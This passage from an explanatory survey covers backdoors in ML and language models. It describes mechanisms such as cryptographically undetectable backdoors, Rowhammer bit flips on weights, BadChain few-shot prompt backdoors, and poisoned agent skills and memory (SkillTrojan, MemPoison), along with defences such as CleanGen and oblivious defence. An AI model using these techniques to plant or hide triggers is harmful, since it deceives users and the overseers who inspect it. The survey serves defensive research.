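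- *LoRA-Patch* (2026) measures how far an adapter has moved the direction that a model uses internally when it refuses a request. Five backdoored adapters had moved it much more than a clean one, but a single clean adapter is little to compare with.
- *Plato's Form* (2026) simulates many attacks on a base model and stores what they have in common, so that the defender can reuse it on other models built on the same base.

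The remaining method in Antipov's report works during training. The trainer adds a few extra blocks to the model, steers the backdoor into one of them, and switches that block off before deploying the model. In most tests, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. This protects a developer who trains on data of unknown quality, but it doesn't help with a model someone else trained.

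### Blocking the target behaviour

A defender who can't repair a language model can try to correct its output as it generates text. A backdoored model gives unusually high probabilities to the words the attacker wants, so *CleanGen* (2024) runs a second model alongside the suspect one for comparison. When the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the second model does, CleanGen replaces it with the second model's prediction. The second model can be weaker, and can even have its own backdoor, as long as the same trigger doesn't affect both. Two models trained on the same poisoned web pages might share a trigger.

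Changing the model's internal activity has been less successful. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations in one direction as they generated text. They took the direction from a published method for detecting when a backdoored model is about to misbehave, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger did better, but a defender who knew the trigger could simply block it.

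### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these defences look for traces that known attacks happen to leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor doesn't have to leave any.

Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid for the message, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer.

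The signature can be invisible. A common type has 512 bits, and a small 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 brightness values. The attacker could store each bit in the last binary digit of a different brightness value, which changes that value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Every image needs a different signature, so a defender has no fixed pattern to find.

A defender who can only query the altered model can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. But one who can read its weights may notice the signature check and suspect a backdoor. Even then, trigger inversion would fail to find the trigger, because knowing how to check a signature doesn't make it possible to forge one.

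The second construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has both the weights and the training data. It applies to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret direction, then trains the rest of the network honestly. Cryptographers believe no efficient program can tell these numbers from ordinary random ones. Someone who knows the direction can change the network's answer by slightly altering the input.

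| | Defender can only send inputs | Defender can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models to which the proof applies | any classifier | simple networks with a random, fixed first layer |
| How the attacker hides the backdoor | by adding a signature check | by choosing the random numbers |
| What the attacker relies on | nobody can forge signatures | nobody can tell the chosen numbers from random ones |
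| What the defender can't do | find an input on which the two models differ | tell whether the model has a backdoor |

The stronger result doesn't cover the deep networks and language models that people use today, where training changes every layer, but that doesn't mean they are safe. Both constructions also need an attacker who builds or trains the model. An attacker who only poisons data has to get the network to learn the trigger from examples, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* found that this is hard when the trigger follows a complex rule.

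### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) describes a way to use the model without showing it the input that might contain the trigger. The method works when the correct answers follow a rule with a known mathematical structure.

Suppose the correct answer to an input of two numbers is 3 times the first plus 2 times the second. The defender knows that the rule is linear but doesn't know the 3 and the 2. A model has learned the rule, but an attacker has made it answer 0 whenever the second number is exactly 5. A user wants the answer for (4, 5), which should be 22. Instead of asking the model directly, the defender picks two random numbers, such as (7, −2), and asks for two other answers:

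model's answer for (7, −2) = 17

model's answer for (4, 5) + (7, −2) = (11, 3) is 39

39 − 17 = 22

Subtracting gives the right answer because the rule is linear. Neither question contained the trigger, and the attacker couldn't have prepared for them because the defender chose the numbers at random. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Running the procedure five times with new random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of a wrong answer to less than one in 10,000.

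Goldwasser and colleagues prove results of this kind for rules that are close to linear or polynomial. For another class of rules, they show how to use the old model's answers to build a new model without the backdoor. The defender only needs to send the model inputs, so the methods work even when the weights are secret. Whether the methods work depends on the true rule, which the attacker can't change, not on how cleverly the attacker built the model.

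The same condition rules out most of the models discussed here. If a random photograph is added to a picture of a stop sign, nobody can use the label of the result to work out the label of the original, and nobody knows a comparable rule for finding the right answer to a question in English. For such tasks, defenders can still try to destroy the trigger by altering the input, as with the autoencoder of 2017. Slight random noise would break a signature written into the last digits of an image, since a single wrong bit makes the signature invalid. But an attacker who expected the noise could store the signature in a way that tolerates some errors.

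## Which attacks and failures fall outside the two-phase model?

The two-phase model puts injection before deployment, so most of these defences examine the training data or the finished network. The model also assumes that injection changes the weights, that someone intended the result, and that this person was hostile. Each assumption fails in at least one known case.

| Case | Injection before deployment? | Weights changed? | Intended? | Hostile? |
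|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits flipped in a running model's memory | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Poisoned examples in a prompt | no | no | yes | yes |
| Pattern that works on an honestly trained model | no injection | only by honest training | no | only if someone exploits it |
| Ownership watermark, or trap for adversarial inputs | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Flipping bits in a running model

Before a computer runs a model, it copies the weights from disk into memory. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds. The cells are so close together that rapid, repeated access to one row disturbs the rows beside it, and a few cells there lose or gain enough charge to flip their bits before the next refresh. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets an ordinary program change another program's data while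 accessing only its own, provided both use the same memory chip, as can happen when customers share a cloud server.

Flipping one bit can change a weight a lot. Some networks store each weight as an eight-bit whole number from −128 to 127 and multiply it by a fixed scale. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.05 is stored as 5. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight to 0.04, but flipping the second-highest changes it to 0.69, and flipping the highest changes it to −1.23.

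The attacker can't flip just any bit. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, tested a region of memory and found that only 0.036% of its cells would flip. They estimated the chance that some 4-kilobyte page in that region had vulnerable cells in exactly the places an attacker needed. It was almost 100% for one cell, 3% for two and 0.003% for three. They therefore designed a backdoor that needs at most one flip per page, and calculated the trigger together with the flips. By flipping 10 of the 2.2 million bits in a small image classifier, they achieved an attack success rate of 92% and a clean accuracy of 89%. (Those figures are from the paper's abstract. Its introduction gives 94% and 91%.)

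Papers on these attacks also describe an offline and an online phase, but they divide the attack differently. Here, "online" means that the victim's model is already in memory when the attacker changes it, whereas in other work on backdoors it can mean the triggering phase.

| What happens | Two-phase model | Papers on memory faults |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies the model and the memory chip, and calculates a trigger | preparation | offline phase |
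| Bits flip, which changes the weights | injection | online phase |
| An input with the trigger arrives | triggering | the result of the attack |

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ROBBIN* that earlier bit-flip attacks were unreliable because flipping the intended bits also flips others nearby. When they tried an earlier method that needs only a single flip on VGG-16, a common image network, the unintended flips on one chip reduced clean accuracy from 93.3% to 52.5%. Their own method accounts for every flip a chip is known to produce. On three memory chips and two networks, it had a success rate of about 90% and kept clean accuracy above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% for the untouched networks.

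The changed weights explain only part of that success rate. In one test, the researchers kept a network out of the vulnerable memory, so no bits flipped. The trigger still worked 62% of the time on the 8-bit version of the network and 49% on the 32-bit version, compared with 95% and 90% after the attack. The trigger is a calculated pattern that covers about a tenth of the image, so it already acts as an adversarial example on the clean network.

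In some computers, the main processor and the graphics processor share memory. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) showed that a program on the main processor can corrupt weights that the graphics processor then uses. Across three networks, each in two number formats, the attack's success rate averaged 88.9%. Accuracy on clean inputs averaged 86.3%, about 6 points lower than before the attack. One network lost 11 points, which could make it fail the acceptance test in *BadNets*, but here the user may have finished testing before the attack began.

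Before the bits are flipped, even a test that included the trigger pattern would find no backdoor. An inspection afterwards can miss it too, because the flips exist only in memory. A fresh copy loaded from disk is clean and has the correct hash. Wang and colleagues detected the attack by hashing the weights in memory just before the model's first use, which took 2 to 206 milliseconds. They ran this check only once, so it would miss bits that flipped later, and they tested only one type of Intel processor.

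### A backdoor in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples placed before the user's question. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this ability to create a backdoor without access to the training data or the weights. They added a trigger to some of the example questions and an extra reasoning step to the matching answers, such as multiplying the result by 2.1. The model then tends to add the same step when the user's question contains the trigger, and usually answers normally when it doesn't.

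The attack's average success rate over six sets of questions ranged from 76.6% for Llama 2 to 97.0% for GPT-4, the most capable of the four models tested. Both models date from 2023. These rates count answers that include the attacker's reasoning step. To give the exact answer the attacker wanted, the model must also solve the original problem correctly. In one test on difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4 included the step 82.4% of the time but gave the attacker's exact answer only 47.1%.

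The attack needs the extra step. When the examples contained only the trigger and a wrong answer, the success rate never exceeded 18.3%. The backdoor can also depend on the trigger's position. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 followed it 97% of the time when the trigger came at the end of the question, as in the examples, but only 6% of the time when it came in the middle.

This backdoor exists only in the prompt, so searching the weights or the training data can't reveal it, and it disappears when the prompt is removed. Xiang and colleagues tried to disrupt it by shuffling the reasoning steps in the examples. On the school problems, shuffling lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-4 to 37.7%, but it also lowered GPT-4's accuracy with clean examples from 91.2% to 83.6%.

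*Thought-Transfer* (2026) points out that backdoors placed in the prompt require the attacker to interfere while the model is in use. The attacker could be a dishonest seller of ready-made prompts or someone who intercepts the user's messages. An attacker who can rewrite every message has little need for a backdoor, because they could tell the model to give a wrong answer. A backdoor is more useful to someone who supplies examples that other people reuse, but then the trigger has to get into the user's question some other way. Researchers still count these attacks as backdoors. *Critical-CoT* (2026), for example, treats backdoors in the prompt and backdoors from fine-tuning as two forms of the same threat.

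Agents make the idea more practical because they keep and reuse text:

- *ElasticBack* (2026) hides a conditional rule in a skill, a document of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The trigger is in the user's request.
- *SkillTrojan* (2026) puts the backdoor in skills that contain program code, where it persists from one task to the next.
- In *MemPoison* (2026), the attacker talks to an agent until it saves a poisoned note in its long-term memory. The note has no effect until a query contains the trigger.

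In all three cases, the model's weights stay clean and the backdoor is in something the model reads or runs. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) accordingly defines a backdoor as a property of the whole agent, including its planning, memory and tools. Defenders can read a saved note or a skill document, which they can't do with a rule in the weights. But *SkillTrojan* argues that existing defences mostly monitor the model's inputs and outputs instead of inspecting such text.

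### Triggers that nobody planted

Models trained without tampering can also respond to a pattern as if someone had planted a backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 such "natural backdoors" in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the target label on 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding one word could reverse the classification of 90% of the reviews tested.

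The TrojAI programme looked for natural trojans among the clean models in its competition. Reese and colleagues picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. A false alarm doesn't prove that a model has a natural trojan, so the organisers also calculated patches for clean and backdoored traffic-sign recognition networks. Some patches reproduced planted triggers. The others worked about equally well on both kinds of network. None of these that matched the planted triggers in size and position worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

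On this evidence, natural trojans are weaker than planted ones, which seems to conflict with the 93.8% that Tao and colleagues found. The choice of models may explain the difference. The TrojAI organisers had trained theirs to resist adversarial examples, partly to make planted triggers stand out, whereas the downloaded models were simply ones people had published.

An attack that uses a natural trojan has a triggering phase but no injection phase. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that has learned to associate sports fields with schools. An army could build a football pitch on its base so that the classifier labels the base a school. The pitch acts as a trigger, although the association came from an ordinary mistake in training. If the base already had a pitch for its soldiers, the classifier would give the same wrong answer without any attack.

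Natural trojans therefore blur the line between a backdoor and a learned shortcut, which fits the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues that a trigger is a feature like any other. Tao and colleagues define a backdoor without any reference to its origin. Their definition has four conditions:

- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Some fixed way of altering an input makes the model give the target label.
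- The same alteration works on most inputs of the class under attack.
- A person would still give the altered input its original label.

The fixed alteration can be a rule that produces a different pattern for each image, so the definition also covers attacks like Nguyen and Tran's.

This definition comes close to describing an adversarial example that works on many images. Tao and colleagues distinguish the two by noting that the standard version of such an attack makes only tiny changes and has no particular target label. However, some adversarial patches are visible and have a target label. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* observes that simple pixel-pattern backdoors have the same effect as these patches but also require the attacker to modify the model. Modifying the model lets the attacker choose the pattern freely and, judging by the TrojAI tests, makes the trigger more reliable.

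An alarm caused by a natural backdoor is a false alarm to someone looking for sabotage. It is still a real warning to anyone deciding whether the model is safe to use, because an attacker who finds the pattern can exploit it. Retraining can help in either case. Tao and colleagues report that they could remove the natural backdoors they studied with an accuracy loss of less than 2%.

### Backdoors that protect the owner

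A model's owner can use a backdoor to prove that someone has copied it. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018). The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then sends those inputs to a suspected copy. Suppose there are ten secret images, each assigned one of ten labels at random. If an unrelated model had a one-in-ten chance of matching each label, its chance of matching all ten would be one in ten billion.

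Such a watermark has both phases of a backdoor attack, and its owner, like an attacker, wants it to survive fine-tuning. Methods for removing malicious backdoors could therefore help a thief remove the watermark. A customer who scans the model may be unable to tell whether a hidden rule is a watermark or a malicious backdoor.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (*Gotta Catch 'Em All*, 2019) plant backdoors as traps for people who make adversarial examples. They call these "trapdoors", a word that other authors use for malicious backdoors. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, which has to stay hidden, a trapdoor works only if attackers find it. It provides an easy shortcut to a wrong label, so an attacker's search for an adversarial example tends to lead to it. The network's owner records how the neurons respond to the trapdoor in advance, then rejects any input that produces a similar response.

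In experiments, the trapdoor defence detected adversarial examples from several leading methods with high accuracy and hardly affected normal classification. It assumes that attackers can see the network but not the detector. Shortly before publication, the researchers and an outside collaborator designed attacks specifically against trapdoors, and these weakened the defence.

Protective backdoors can also control what a language model does for different people. A trigger in the system prompt might make the model refuse unsafe requests or unlock answers for authorised users. In a related method, BackdoorAlign, a company plants a secret trigger that keeps its safety rules working after a customer fine-tunes the model. *Backdoor4Good* argues that intent and governance decide whether a backdoor is a threat or a safety feature. The mechanism can serve either purpose, but if a trigger unlocks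 restricted answers, anyone who learns it can use it, whatever its designer intended.

### A description that covers every case

All of these cases fit a broader description, in which a system behaves normally unless a certain condition is met and then reliably does something else. *Backdoor4Good* expresses this as a formula for protective backdoors, and it works equally well for the others:

output for input x = U(x) if the condition is met, and f(x) otherwise

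Here f is the normal behaviour and U is the special behaviour. For prompts and agents, "system" has to include the model's weights and the text and programs around the model.

The two-phase model helps a defender identify when someone could have tampered with the network, and therefore which data, code and files to check. The formula doesn't include when the rule appeared, where it is stored or whether anyone put it there, so a defender can't use it to distinguish an attack from a training mistake or a watermark.

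The two-phase model also covers too much. *Backdoor4Good* suggests that even an explicit instruction about the style of a text can count as a harmless, user-controlled backdoor. A correct sign classifier would also fit, with "the picture shows a stop sign" as the condition and "stop" as the special behaviour. Excluding such cases requires a standard for what the system should have done. Tao and colleagues use the label a person would give, which works for a stop sign with a sticker on it, but people may disagree about the right answer to a request made to a language model.
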